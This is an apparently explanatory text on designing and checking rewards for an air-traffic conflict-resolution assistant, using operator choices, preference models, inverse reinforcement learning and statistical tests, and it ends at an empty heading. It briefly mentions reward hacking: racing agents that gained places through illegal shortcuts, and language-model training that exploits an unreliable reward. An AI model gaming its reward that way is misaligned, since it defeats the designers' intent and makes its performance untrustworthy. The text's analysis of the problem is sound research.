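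Mistakes can occur when a description is turned into a formula. The researchers describe their route penalty as gentle near the centreline and rising sharply towards the sector boundary, but their formula rises fastest about 4 miles from the centreline and is already levelling off at 10 miles. The separate bonus for staying inside the sector may make up for this, but a controller who approved the description would not have approved this curve. Interviews also rarely produce weights. A controller may say that safety comes first, but a reward based literally on that would send every aircraft on a long detour to gain a little more room.

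Experts can instead watch what the program does and criticise it. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) did this with a racing game in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*. A language model wrote several reward formulas, and the researchers trained drivers on the most promising ones. One researcher then watched the best driver and wrote down what to change, and the language model revised the formulas. The cycle ran four times. All ten runs ended with a driver that stayed within set limits for collisions and leaving the track, compared with three of ten when a language model wrote the criticism.

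Human criticism evidently helped, though all of it came from one person. A critic can also object only to faults that come up. Some of the drivers gained places by taking illegal shortcuts, so the researchers had to include time off the track when judging them. A controller who watches a program resolve 20 conflicts will help remove the faults visible in those 20. Each round of criticism also requires new training.

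Choosing between two proposals is less work than criticising one. The expert supplies a series of such choices, and a statistical model turns them into scores. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that an expert prefers A to B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives 88%. Developers learn a reward by looking for the weights that make the experts' recorded choices most probable. Ma and colleagues used the same model more simply, to rank trained drivers from the preferences of an AI model that had seen the driving data and video. They also showed pairs of drivers to ten people who knew the game. Any two people agreed on 79% of the comparisons, and the AI model agreed with them on 74%.

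Even people who know the task disagree on about one comparison in five. The Bradley–Terry model treats this disagreement as random error, but it may reflect consistent differences in preference. If half the controllers firmly prefer turning left and half firmly prefer turning right, both options get the same score, as they would if no controller had a preference.

Developers can also use recorded preferences to check an existing reward. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes scoring the reward by the share of comparisons on which it agrees with the expert, minus the share on which it disagrees. The score is 1 for full agreement and −1 for full disagreement. The paper warns that this will mislead developers if people's stated preferences differ from what they really believe. The score also needs a fair amount of data. In the racing study, it needed about 100 comparisons before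 it was comfortably better than chance at predicting which trained driver would come out ahead.

### Working backwards from choices to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses experts' recorded choices, as behaviour cloning does, so nobody has to question the experts. An algorithm searches for a reward under which those choices score well. The advantage is that this reward may carry over to situations where nobody has recorded a choice. A clone of the controller learns only that the controller picked H in certain traffic, whereas a reward with the right w could rank the options in a conflict that isn't in the recordings.

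The difficulty is that countless reward functions can produce the same optimal behaviour, as *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes. If controllers always chose H, the record would fit w = 0.7 and w = 70 equally well, since both are above 2/3. But in a new conflict where one more mile of separation requires five more miles of flying, the assistant would propose the shorter route with w = 0.7 and the longer one with w = 70.

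Other changes to a reward make no difference to behaviour anywhere. Doubling every score leaves the best action the same. Ng, Harada and Russell described another such change in 1999, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′. Φ can be any scoring of situations, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Over a long run, the Φ added at each step is subtracted at the next, until only −Φ(s₀) remains. No later decision can affect this term, because s₀ is the situation in which the flight started. A reward of zero for everything also fits any behaviour, because it makes every choice equally good.

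In the racing study, Ma and colleagues measured how closely each computer-written reward resembled the one that experts had designed for GT Sophy, a program that beats top human players. Resemblance had almost no relation to how well the resulting driver did, with a correlation of −0.18.

Real controllers don't always choose H, so the fit also needs an assumption about how they err. A common assumption is that they choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures their consistency. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is very large they almost always choose the option with the highest R. The Bradley–Terry formula is the case with two options and β = 1.

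In the example, controllers chose H seven times as often as O, and H scores 3w − 2 more than O. The assumption therefore requires β(3w − 2) = ln 7 = 1.95. If β is 5, w is 0.80; if β is 1, w is 1.32; and if β is 0.5, w is 1.96. If the developers think the controllers are less reliable, they will conclude that controllers value separation more. They can't determine which pair of β and w is right from the 80 choices between H and O.

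The 20 choices of G give a second equation. Controllers chose H 3.5 times as often as G, so β(1 + w) = ln 3.5 = 1.25. Together, the two equations give w = 2.46 and β = 0.36, which reproduce the record of 70, 10 and 20 exactly. This exact fit is weak evidence for the values, because two unknowns can often fit two ratios perfectly. The values also depend on the assumption that choosing G was a mistake. If a thunderstorm blocked H each time, the fit counts 20 sound decisions as mistakes, which raises w. Without those cases, the record shows only that w is above 2/3.

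Even that conclusion depends on errors being random. If the 9-mile spacing is an outdated habit that the whole control room shares, the algorithm will treat it as a strong preference for separation, and the inferred reward will preserve the habit just as a clone would.

### Putting expert choices into the training

Developers can also keep their own reward and use expert choices to guide training. Hermans (2021), in *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, trained a program to resolve conflicts between two aircraft, using the same kind of picture as Nunes and colleagues. The reward subtracted 100 points for a loss of separation and 5 for each turn, and added up to 1 point per ten-second step for pointing the aircraft at its destination.

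The program learned a value Q(s, a) for each action, which is the total expected reward from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Before practising, it trained on several hundred demonstrations, with a penalty unless the demonstrated action's value was at least 15 points higher than any other action's. The demonstrations stayed in its training data while it practised.

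The demonstrator was a conflict-resolution algorithm, not a controller. Hermans restricted it to turns of 5 degrees to leave the program room to improve on it. In one crossing conflict, the demonstrator made six such turns, and so did the program after learning from the demonstrations. After further training on the reward, the program still turned the same way at about the same time, but it made two turns of 10 degrees and one of 5. It scored 60.5, compared with the demonstrator's 47.8. Making three fewer turns saved 15 points, more than the entire 12.7-point gain. The program therefore reduced the number of commands, which the reward clearly penalised, but otherwise kept the demonstrator's solution.

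That is roughly what developers would want from such a method, but the evidence is limited. In two other conflicts, the program avoided a loss of separation after studying but hadn't yet matched the demonstrator. While practising, it tried a random action only once in 100 steps, so it may have stayed close to the demonstrations because it tried little else. Hermans also warns that the method is sensitive to inconsistent demonstrations. The algorithm solved every conflict consistently, but van Rooijen and colleagues and Guleria found that people often do not.

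A more direct method is to reward the program for resembling the expert. In another of Hermans's experiments, the reward included 40 points for steering the aircraft in front of the other one, which some controllers prefer even when it makes the flight longer. The bonus equalled the penalty for eight turns, and the program learned to pass in front.

In *An Interactive Conflict Solver for Learning Air Traffic Conflict Resolutions*, Tran, Pham and colleagues built the reward around similarity to a controller's solutions. They showed one controller 500 conflicts on a screen, each with five aircraft. The controller resolved each conflict by dragging a turning point on one aircraft's route. The program then learned to place the turning point itself. Its penalty was 1,000 times a measure of lost separation plus 1.5 times the distance between its turning point and the controller's. The researchers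 chose both weights by experiment.

Tran and colleagues trained the program on 400 conflicts and tested it on the other 100. In more than 65% of the test cases, its turning point was within about 10 nautical miles of the controller's. They take this as a sign that the program had captured the controller's preferences, although 10 nautical miles is twice the minimum separation.

The safety term gives this method an advantage over plain cloning, because it heavily penalises a turning point that is close to the controller's but brings two aircraft too near each other. But the reward has no term for distance flown, delay or number of commands, so reinforcement learning here trains the program to imitate one person. Once the aircraft are safely apart, the program can improve its score only by moving its turning point closer to the controller's. It gets a perfect score by copying the controller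 exactly, and it would lose points for finding a shorter, equally safe route.

### Tracing a proposal to its terms

An expert who sees only the final proposal can't tell whether a strange suggestion comes from a bad weight, a missing term or a good idea. Reward decomposition helps by keeping the terms apart. The program learns a separate value for each term, and it chooses the action with the highest sum:

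Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

With w = 1 in the invented example, H scores −3 for distance and −1 for separation, while O scores −1 and −4. The assistant can show that, compared with O, H loses 2 points on distance and gains 3 on separation. A controller who considers 6 miles ample at this crossing then knows to question the separation weight, and one who wants H because the pilot is slow to respond can see that no term in the reward covers this.

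Hermans used three reward terms, for losses of separation, turns and heading. The separate values for these terms showed that the program generally prioritised avoiding turns over keeping the flight short, which a designer could then correct. They also showed that, 40 seconds into one conflict, the program predicted a positive value for the separation term, which can only be 0 or −100. Hermans suspects that the training algorithm caused this error. The program still resolved the conflict, so its behaviour did not reveal the error, and Hermans could not say how else anyone would have found it.

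This was a tool for the designer, and Hermans did not test whether it helps controllers. If controllers used it, a faulty value could do harm, because they would receive a confident explanation based on a wrong number. Mehmeti and colleagues plan to add reward decomposition to their system, but so far they show saliency maps, which indicate how strongly each input affects the program's values. The position of the no-fly zone, for instance, mattered most when the aircraft was near it. An expert can see from these maps which inputs the program relied on, but not how it traded one aim against another.

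### When tuning turns into copying

With any of these methods, developers can tune the reward until the assistant agrees with experts, then treat that agreement as independent evidence. Suppose developers start with w = 0.5 and the assistant proposes O. The controllers object, so the developers raise w to 1, and the assistant now proposes H. The developers then report that an assistant trained only to optimise a reward agrees with controllers in 70 cases out of 100, and present this as evidence that the reward is sound and the controllers are close to optimal.

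The agreement between the reward and the controllers is not evidence for either. The developers adjusted the reward until its best action matched the controllers' habit, so the reward has become a way of copying them. If their habit had been to fly O, the same process would have stopped at a weight below 2/3, and the developers would have reported the same agreement. Agreement between a reward and an expert supports both only if they could have disagreed and the developers would have let the disagreement stand.

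Tran and colleagues' study is the extreme case, because the program learns to reduce its distance from the controller's solution, and that distance is also the main measure of its success. A good result therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the controller's solutions were good. Carvell and colleagues avoided copying by tuning their weights against general criteria, such as reaching the exit, rather than against any controller's tracks. But those criteria are also part of the reward, so meeting them doesn't confirm that they were the right ones.

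Developers can keep some independence by tuning the reward on one set of conflicts and testing it on another. Controllers' preference for H over O implies that w is above 2/3. If, in a second kind of conflict, they accept 6 miles of separation rather than add four miles of flying to keep 9, then w is below 4/3. In a third kind, two more miles of flying would raise the separation from 8 miles to 9, and every weight between 2/3 and 4/3 predicts that controllers will choose the shorter route. A reward that passes several such tests has captured more than a list of past choices. If controllers choose the longer route, the reward is missing something.

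The test cases need to include quiet traffic as well as difficult conflicts. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) found that situations rated easy by a simple measure of difficulty could still expose faults in a reward. In one, a simulated car crashed on a road with only two other vehicles. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) suggests treating a designed reward as evidence of what its designers want, interpreted in light of the cases they had in mind. Its method infers which true objectives could have led to the reward and plans cautiously in situations the designers did not foresee. On this view, a weight tuned on crossing traffic is weak evidence of what the designers want when aircraft meet head-on.

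Testing on new cases shows only whether the reward predicts what controllers do. If they leave too much room everywhere, a reward fitted to half of their choices will still predict the other half very well.

Developers can get around this by asking experts for aims instead of actions. Safety specialists could, for example, study how far aircraft stray from their predicted tracks and choose a weight, w, for each mile of separation before anyone sees what the assistant proposes. If they chose w = 1, the match with the controllers' habit would be informative, because they might have chosen 0.4. If they chose 0.4, O would deserve serious study as a possible improvement. The specialists' judgment is never fully independent of past practice, since those who were once controllers may choose a weight that justifies what they used to do. That independence is also lost if the developers change the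 weight when they don't like the advice.

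## Testing whether operator choices and reward optima really differ

An assistant trained on a reward may give much the same advice as one that copies operators. Nunes and colleagues included the condition "assuming that they differ" in one of their hypotheses, and some personal and optimised proposals in the MAHALO experiment were similar. A team that has a record of operators' choices and a designed reward can check for a difference before any operator sees the assistant. The team decides what to compare, measures how much operators vary, calculates how far their choices fall short of the optimum under the reward, and then checks whether any version of the reward would justify those choices.

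### Deciding what to compare

Single actions are the easiest to compare, but comparing them can exaggerate disagreement. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) describes a simulation in which five controllers and nine trainees each solved the same conflict four times. In 22 of the 56 runs they gave more than one instruction, sometimes because they preferred to turn both aircraft a little rather than one a lot. A team that compares only first instructions can record a disagreement between two people who got the aircraft past each other in the same order.

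Timing causes a similar problem. Mercer, Gomez and colleagues, in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, reviewed screen recordings of eight retired controllers in a NASA simulation. The controllers sometimes delayed an instruction to fit it into a larger plan. If an assistant proposes the same instruction a minute earlier, its choice differs from the controller's at that moment but not over the whole flight.

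Comparing whole trajectories avoids both problems, though the team then has to decide how far apart two tracks must be to count as different. The team can also compare outcomes, such as the closest point of approach or the extra distance flown, but averages can hide differences. In the MAHALO simulations, Westin and colleagues noticed that controllers tended to fall into two groups according to how much separation they left. If half leave 6 miles, half leave 10, and the assistant always leaves 8, the averages are identical even though no controller leaves 8 miles.

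*How do my distributions differ?* (Calignano, Perugini and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions with an overlapping index. For outcomes sorted into categories, the index adds up the smaller of the two shares in each category. It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no categories in common, as in this example.

The reward combines the outcomes into one score, which can be used to measure how much each disagreement matters. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point per extra mile and 500 points for a loss of separation. One assistant disagrees with the controllers in 90 conflicts out of 100 and adds a tenth of a mile each time, which lowers the reward by an average of 0.09 points per conflict. Another agrees in 99 conflicts but loses separation in the remaining one, which lowers the reward by an average of 5 points per conflict. The grid network of de Jong and colleagues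 was a real example of frequent disagreement that did little harm. A team should report both the rate of disagreement and the reward lost, and examine the cases with the largest losses individually.

### Measuring the noise floor

Operators disagree with each other and with their own earlier choices. The noise floor is the rate of this disagreement without any assistant. To measure it, a team gives the same situation to several operators, and to the same operator more than once, disguising the repeats.

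Westin, Hilburn and Borst showed 14 participants the same conflict between two aircraft four times. The aircraft converged at right angles, at the same speed and equally far from the crossing, so neither was the obvious one to move. The researchers mirrored the traffic picture and mixed in other scenarios so that participants would not recognise the repeats. Eight participants turned each aircraft twice. Only one chose the same aircraft, type of instruction and direction all four times.

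The participants look much more alike when compared by which aircraft passed behind. Eight of them each repeated one order in at least three of their four runs, and seven of those eight favoured the same order as each other. The noise floor therefore depends on how the team describes a choice, and the team has to describe the assistant's choices in the same way. The symmetrical conflict probably also made people's choice of aircraft more arbitrary than in ordinary traffic.

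Other controllers have been inconsistent too. In MAHALO, most varied their choice of aircraft, the direction of the turn and the separation across six repeats of a conflict. In an earlier project, MUFASA, researchers showed controllers replays of their own solutions but presented them as a machine's advice. Westin and colleagues report that the controllers rejected almost 25% of these replays.

Operators' choices also depend on their working conditions. In some runs, Mercer and colleagues blanked the radar screen until the software found a conflict. Controllers in those runs tended to fix the conflict straight away, whereas those who had been watching the traffic planned further ahead. A noise floor measured in one set-up may therefore not apply to the other.

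### When 42% disagreement is normal

In this invented case, six controllers each solve 50 conflicts twice without knowing that the conflicts repeat. They can turn either aircraft left or right, so there are four options. For each controller, a different colleague solves the same conflicts once, and the assistant proposes a solution to each one. Every controller makes 100 choices, so the percentages are also counts.

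| Controller | Disagrees with assistant | Disagrees with colleague | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 47% | −9 |
| 2 | 46% | 40% | +6 |
| 3 | 40% | 44% | −4 |
| 4 | 47% | 40% | +7 |
| 5 | 37% | 45% | −8 |
| 6 | 44% | 42% | +2 |
| Average | 42% | 43% | −1 |

Suppose the controllers also depart from their own earlier choice 29% of the time. At 42%, the assistant disagrees with a controller about as often as a colleague does, but more often than the controller would on another day. The 42% figure alone would therefore make the conflict between the assistant and the controllers look more serious than it is. The assistant's choices could pass for those of another controller, but they don't match any one controller's closely enough for it to serve as a personal model.

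*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about language models that label data in place of people. Individual humans don't match the majority perfectly either, so nobody can tell whether a model's score is good without knowing how well a human would do.

An assistant can also agree with operators more often than they agree with each other. In the example with options H, O and G, two controllers who each chose in the recorded proportions would agree in 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.2² = 54% of cases, while an assistant that always proposed H would agree with them in 70%. A copy that reaches the noise floor may therefore still have room to improve.

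Some agreement happens by chance, especially when one option is popular. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* describes Cohen's kappa as the most common index that corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if both sides chose independently at their usual rates. Suppose the controllers, their colleagues and the assistant all choose one option 40% of the time and each of the other three 20%. Then Pₑ is 0.4² + 3 × 0.2² = 0.28. Kappa is 0.42 between controllers and the assistant, 0.40 between controllers and colleagues, and 0.60 between a controller's first and second attempts.

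Kappa can be low despite high agreement when one option dominates. If two controllers each choose a turn in 95 conflicts out of 100 and a climb in 5, but never climb in the same conflict, they agree 90% of the time and kappa is −0.05. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that kappa gives no credit for agreement that comes from expertise, such as when two people correctly see that most cases call for the same answer. Kappa should therefore be reported with the raw figures. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* also advises checking each category separately, which would show that the two controllers never agree on when to climb.

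Kappa does not show whether the assistant agrees with the group as well as a member does. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, remove one person at a time and test whether the model or the removed person agrees better with the rest. Their test needs the same people to label every item. Omar and colleagues dropped that requirement, so their version would suit a control room where different shifts see different traffic.

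### Testing for a difference and for sameness

The team can use a permutation test to check whether the average difference of −1 point could be due to chance. If the assistant and the colleague were interchangeable, swapping their labels for one controller would only reverse the sign of that controller's difference. With six controllers, there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to assign the signs. In 50 of them, the average is at least 1 point away from zero, so p = 50/64 = 0.78, which is no evidence of a difference. If there are too many combinations to list, the team can draw B of them at random and use p = (b + 1)/(B + 1), where b is the number of draws at least as extreme as the real result.

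The team has to swap all of one controller's labels together, because one controller's choices are not independent evidence. A controller who dislikes left turns may reject left-turning proposals in 30 conflicts out of that one habit. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) shows how to restrict the shuffling so that it preserves such links between measurements. The drawback is that with six controllers, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or 0.03, however many conflicts each one solves.

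A p-value of 0.78 doesn't show that the assistant and the colleagues are alike. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −8.3 to +6.3 points, so the assistant might still disagree with controllers noticeably more often than colleagues do. If a non-significant result counted as proof of sameness, a team could get that proof by testing very few people. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns of this problem in drug trials, where a study too insensitive to detect differences makes two treatments look more alike than they are.

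An equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small enough to accept. The team sets the margin of acceptable difference before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen the confidence interval could choose a margin wide enough to contain it. The team concludes that the two are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. With a margin of 5 points either way, the six controllers are too few to show either a difference or equivalence. If 24 controllers produced the same average and spread, the interval would run from −4.0 to +2.0 and the assistant would pass.

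He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, ran such a test on a language model by substituting it for one human rater at a time. They established equivalence on a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not on a set of political fact-checks (p = 0.155). The second result doesn't show that the model differed from people.

If the team accepts an assistant that agrees with controllers more than their colleagues do, only the upper end of the interval matters. Omar and colleagues prefer this non-inferiority test because an equivalence test can reject a model for being too good. By default, they let disagreement within the group rise by a tenth when the model replaces one person. The test often needed only about 100 items. Under the standard prompt, language models passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

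An assistant can pass a test based on averages and still choose differently from every controller whenever two aircraft meet head-on. The team should therefore list the types of conflict that worry it before the test and examine each separately.

### What the operators' choices cost

Even a clear difference in choices may have little effect on the reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, define the suboptimality gap as the highest total reward any policy could collect minus the total the demonstrator collects. Although this gap is never negative, the operator's shortfall against a particular assistant can be, because the assistant may do worse than the operator once the weights change.

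In the example with H, O and G, the reward subtracts 1 point for each extra mile flown and w points for each mile by which the closest approach falls short of 10. On average, the controllers' recorded choices add 3 miles and leave a shortfall of 1.5 miles, so they score −3 − 1.5w. Suppose specialists regard any w from 0.4 to 1.2 as defensible.

| Weight w | Controllers as recorded | Always O | Always H | Controllers' shortfall against O | Controllers' shortfall against H |
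|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −3.6 | −2.6 | −3.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | −3.9 | −3.4 | −3.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | −4.2 | −4.2 | −3.8 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 1.0 | −4.5 | −5.0 | −4.0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | −4.8 | −5.8 | −4.2 | −1.0 | 0.6 |

An assistant that always proposes O scores higher than the controllers when w is below 0.8 and lower when w is above 0.8. Values on both sides are defensible, so comparing rewards can't establish that O is an improvement. A developer who reported only the row for 0.4 would have a persuasive result that isn't evidence of an improvement.

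H overtakes O at a weight of 2/3, but the changeover comes at 0.8 because the controllers sometimes choose G, which lowers their average. For weights between 2/3 and 0.8, an assistant can therefore beat the controllers' average by proposing O, even though H would be better still.

Always proposing H, however, beats the recorded choices at every weight in the table. If the two distances were all that mattered, the controllers would do better by always making their most common choice.

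This calculation is easy because each conflict involves one decision. When one decision leads to another, the team has to estimate the totals in a simulator or by importance sampling, which reweights past records.

### Whether any weights could justify the choices

The table tries five weights, but an idea from economics makes it possible to check all possible weights at once. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) traces the idea to Samuelson, who in 1938 began to study what people's purchases reveal about their preferences. A shopper who buys tea when coffee is equally affordable reveals that they like tea at least as much as coffee. Afriat later proved that some utility function explains a set of purchases exactly when a certain set of linear inequalities has a solution, which a computer can check quickly.

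In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. For tasks with many steps, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the condition in terms of advantage, which is how much an operator would gain by taking a different action now and then carrying on as usual. A reward fits if the operator's own actions have zero advantage and no other action has a positive advantage.

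For the example, let u be the penalty per extra mile flown and v the penalty per mile of missing separation, so that w = v/u. The penalties are then 3u + v for H, u + 4v for O and 4u + 2v for G. A linear programme looks for the u and v that make the recorded choices as close to optimal as possible:

minimise (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε₁₀₀)/100

subject to:

- penalty of the chosen option − penalty of each alternative ≤ εᵢ, for every case i
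- εᵢ ≥ 0, u ≥ 0, v ≥ 0 and u + v = 1.

Each εᵢ is the amount by which one choice falls short of the best option. The condition u + v = 1 prevents both weights from being zero, which would fit any record. Kim and colleagues warn about a similar useless solution, a constant reward.

If the controller chose H, the case needs no allowance when w is at least 2/3. If the controller chose O, it needs none when w is at most 2/3. For a choice of G to need no allowance, 4u + 2v would have to be at most 3u + v, so u + v would have to be zero or less. That is impossible, so no non-negative weights can make G the better choice.

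The programme gives u = 0.6 and v = 0.4. At these weights, H and O each have a penalty of 2.2 and G has a penalty of 3.2. Each of the 20 choices of G therefore falls short by 1 point and the other 80 choices don't fall short, so the average shortfall is 0.2 points. The zero shortfall for H and O is weak evidence that the weights explain those choices, because the two options tie and a tie justifies any choice between them. But the result identifies the 20 choices that the two distances cannot explain.

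A controller who picks G has therefore either made a mistake or knows something that the features leave out. The test can't distinguish the two. It also doesn't show that the controller is irrational, because an unrestricted reward could give G a bonus. It only rules out explaining the choice with a reward that combines these two features using non-negative weights.

If the controller had information that the record lacks, a condition called "no improving action switches" can be more suitable. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) applies it to a decision-maker who has only partial information. The team takes all the cases in which the operator chose a certain action and checks whether switching them all to another action would raise the average reward. G fails this test too, because switching to H would raise the reward in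 all 20 cases, judging by the recorded features.

Exact optimality is a strict standard for tired operators in heavy traffic. Kim and colleagues let a team set a limit on how far it expects each operator to fall short of optimal, and keep only the rewards consistent with every limit. A trusted instructor might get a small limit and a new trainee a large one. Adding operators can only narrow the set of possible rewards, but if the team overrates an operator and sets the limit too low, it may exclude the true reward.

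### Finding the cause

Suppose the team suspects that a thunderstorm lay across the path of H in the 20 unexplained cases. Adding a large penalty for flying through a storm makes G better than H, but G must also beat O. If the storm left O clear, G beats O only if w is at least 1.5, whereas the ten choices of O imply that w is at most 2/3. The storm can therefore explain the whole record only if it also blocked O, which the team can check in weather archives. The team should define the storm feature from those archives and test it on new cases, because a feature that just marked where controllers chose G would fit the record perfectly without explaining those choices.

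Interviews can reveal a missing feature, but general questions can mislead. After their simulation, Westin, Hilburn and Borst showed participants a picture of the conflict and asked how they would solve it. Nobody said they would turn the second aircraft behind the first, although a right turn that did this made up 34% of their solutions in the simulation. It is safer to replay a particular case and ask what the operator was considering at the time.

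If the interview reveals nothing, other experts can compare the two solutions without knowing which came from the assistant, much as Guleria had two controllers review solutions in random order. They need the same information the operator had. If they see only the two distances, they will reject G for the same reason the linear programme does.

| Result | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
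| Disagreement passes the equivalence test against colleagues | Normal variation between operators | Look for types of conflict in which the disagreement is concentrated |
| No significant difference, but the interval extends beyond the margin | Too little data | Test more operators before drawing a conclusion |
| Disagreement is above the noise floor, but the shortfall is close to zero at every plausible weight | Harmless difference of habit | Check outcomes that the reward omits, such as workload |
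| The sign of the shortfall changes within the plausible weights | Unsettled trade-off in the reward | Have specialists choose the weight without seeing the proposals |
| The operators fall short at every plausible weight, but more extreme weights would justify their choices | Outdated habit, or an aim that the designers undervalue | Interview operators, then run a blind comparison by experts from another control room |
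| No weights justify the choices, and several operators make them in the same circumstances | Missing information, or a shared mistake | Replay the cases in interviews, add a feature and test it on new cases |
| No weights justify the choice, and the operator does not repeat it | Lapse | Run a blind comparison by other experts |
| Disagreement is rare but very costly | Dangerous gap in the assistant's training or in the operators' practice | Simulate each case and have experts review it |

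## Limiting how far the assistant may depart from the operator

When there is a real disagreement between operators and the reward, developers often can't tell which is at fault. They can start from the operator policy and let the reward move the assistant away from it only up to a set limit. This restricts the harm a faulty reward can do but still lets the assistant correct part of a bad habit the operators may have. How well it works depends on how the developers define the limit and how accurately they know what operators would do.

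### A price for unfamiliar proposals

The most common method charges the assistant for favouring actions that operators rarely choose. Let π₀(a) be the probability that an operator takes action a, and π(a) the probability that the assistant proposes it. The KL divergence,

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/π₀(a)),

is 0 when the two match and large when the assistant favours actions that operators almost never take. Training maximises the average reward minus b times this divergence:

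Σ π(a)R(a) − b KL(π‖π₀).

The number b is the price of departing from the operator. To find the best policy, define

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(R(a)/b) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π₀(a) exp(R(a)/b) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(a) = b ln(π*(a)/π₀(a)) + b ln Z. With this in place of R(a), the training objective becomes b ln Z − b KL(π‖π*). The first term is the same for every policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π = π*. The best policy therefore multiplies each of the operator's probabilities by exp(R(a)/b) and rescales the results.

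*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives a similar formula for a series of decisions, replacing R(a) with the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows. Any other policy falls short of the best one by b times its KL divergence from the best policy, accumulated over the decisions.

In the invented example with w = 0.5, the rewards are −3.5 for H (the controllers' habit), −3 for O (the shorter manoeuvre) and −5 for G (the long way round). At b = 1, the products are 0.7 × exp(−3.5) = 0.0211 for H, 0.0050 for O and 0.0013 for G. Dividing each by their sum gives 77%, 18% and 5%.

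| Price b | H | O | G | KL divergence | Agreement with a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers' record | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0 | 54% |
| 5 | 73% | 12% | 15% | 0.01 | 55% |
| 1 | 77% | 18% | 5% | 0.11 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.26 | 53% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 0.66 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 2.03 | 13% |

Controllers choose H seven times as often as O, so O overtakes H only when its half-point lead in reward exceeds b ln 7, which happens when b falls below about 0.26. The coefficient b therefore sets how many extra reward points a rarer option needs. At b = 1, an option that controllers choose one-seventh as often has to score 1.95 points more, which here means saving almost two miles of flying. Specialists can discuss whether that requirement is reasonable more easily than they can discuss b itself.

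Another way to set b is to use the noise floor. An assistant that draws its proposals at random from the row for b = 1 agrees with controllers slightly more often than they agree with each other, but one with b = 0.25 agrees much less often.

Random proposals would be awkward in a control room because the same traffic could produce different advice on different days. If the assistant shows only its most probable action, it proposes H at every penalty above 0.26 and O at every penalty below, so the gradual change in the table becomes an abrupt one.

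The penalty also does little to stop the assistant from dropping useful but less common choices. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains in a study of language-model training, it discourages actions that are unlikely under the reference policy, but not the omission of valid ones. An assistant that drops G and keeps H and O in their recorded proportions has a KL divergence of only 0.22. If G was the route around a thunderstorm, that assistant no longer gives the right advice in one case in five.

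### Strong play that people can predict

Board games are a good test of this method because researchers can measure both how well a program plays and how well it predicts human moves. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) began with programs that copied human players, then added a search that looks ahead for better moves while staying close to the copy's move probabilities.

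In chess, the copy alone predicted 53.2% of the moves of players rated about 1900. Moderate freedom to search raised this to 54.3%, and more freedom lowered it to 52.4%. In Go, the corresponding figures were 57.8% for the copy alone, 58.5% with moderate freedom and 57.1% with more. Some settings that beat the plain copy in more than 90% of games also predicted human moves better than it did.

Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan further ahead, so a program that also plans predicts them better. The gain was much smaller, at 0.2 points, for chess players rated about 1100. Van Rooijen and colleagues found some participants' manoeuvres hard to predict because the participants had planned several moves ahead, and a program that plans could predict these better too.

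In Diplomacy, seven players move at the same time, so each has to anticipate the others. With a penalty weight of 0.1, Jacob and colleagues' program predicted human moves as accurately as the copy and scored 1.4 times as much against it. With a weight of 0.001, it scored about 5% more than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Two earlier programs trained by reinforcement learning predicted only 29% and 38% of moves. Meta later used a version of the method in Cicero (2022), a program that negotiated in English with human Diplomacy players.

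In these games the reward is the result players want, so the experiments show that an optimiser can remain predictable, but they do not show that the penalty protects against a faulty reward.

Language-model developers use the penalty partly for that protection. Their reference policy is the model before reinforcement learning, and their reward is usually a second model fitted to human preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the aim as letting the model change enough to improve its behaviour, but not so much that training exploits the reward where it is unreliable.

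A model that stays close to its reference may also be easier to evaluate. *GUI-Libra* (2026) trained programs to operate apps and websites, and compared their scores on recorded steps with their success in live tasks. The two correlated significantly more strongly for programs trained with a KL penalty than for those trained without one, where the rank correlation was 0.53.

Developers can instead make the reward itself cautious. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained on an ordinary learned reward did much worse without the KL penalty. One trained on a deliberately pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty, even though it moved far from its reference.

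### A cap on every action

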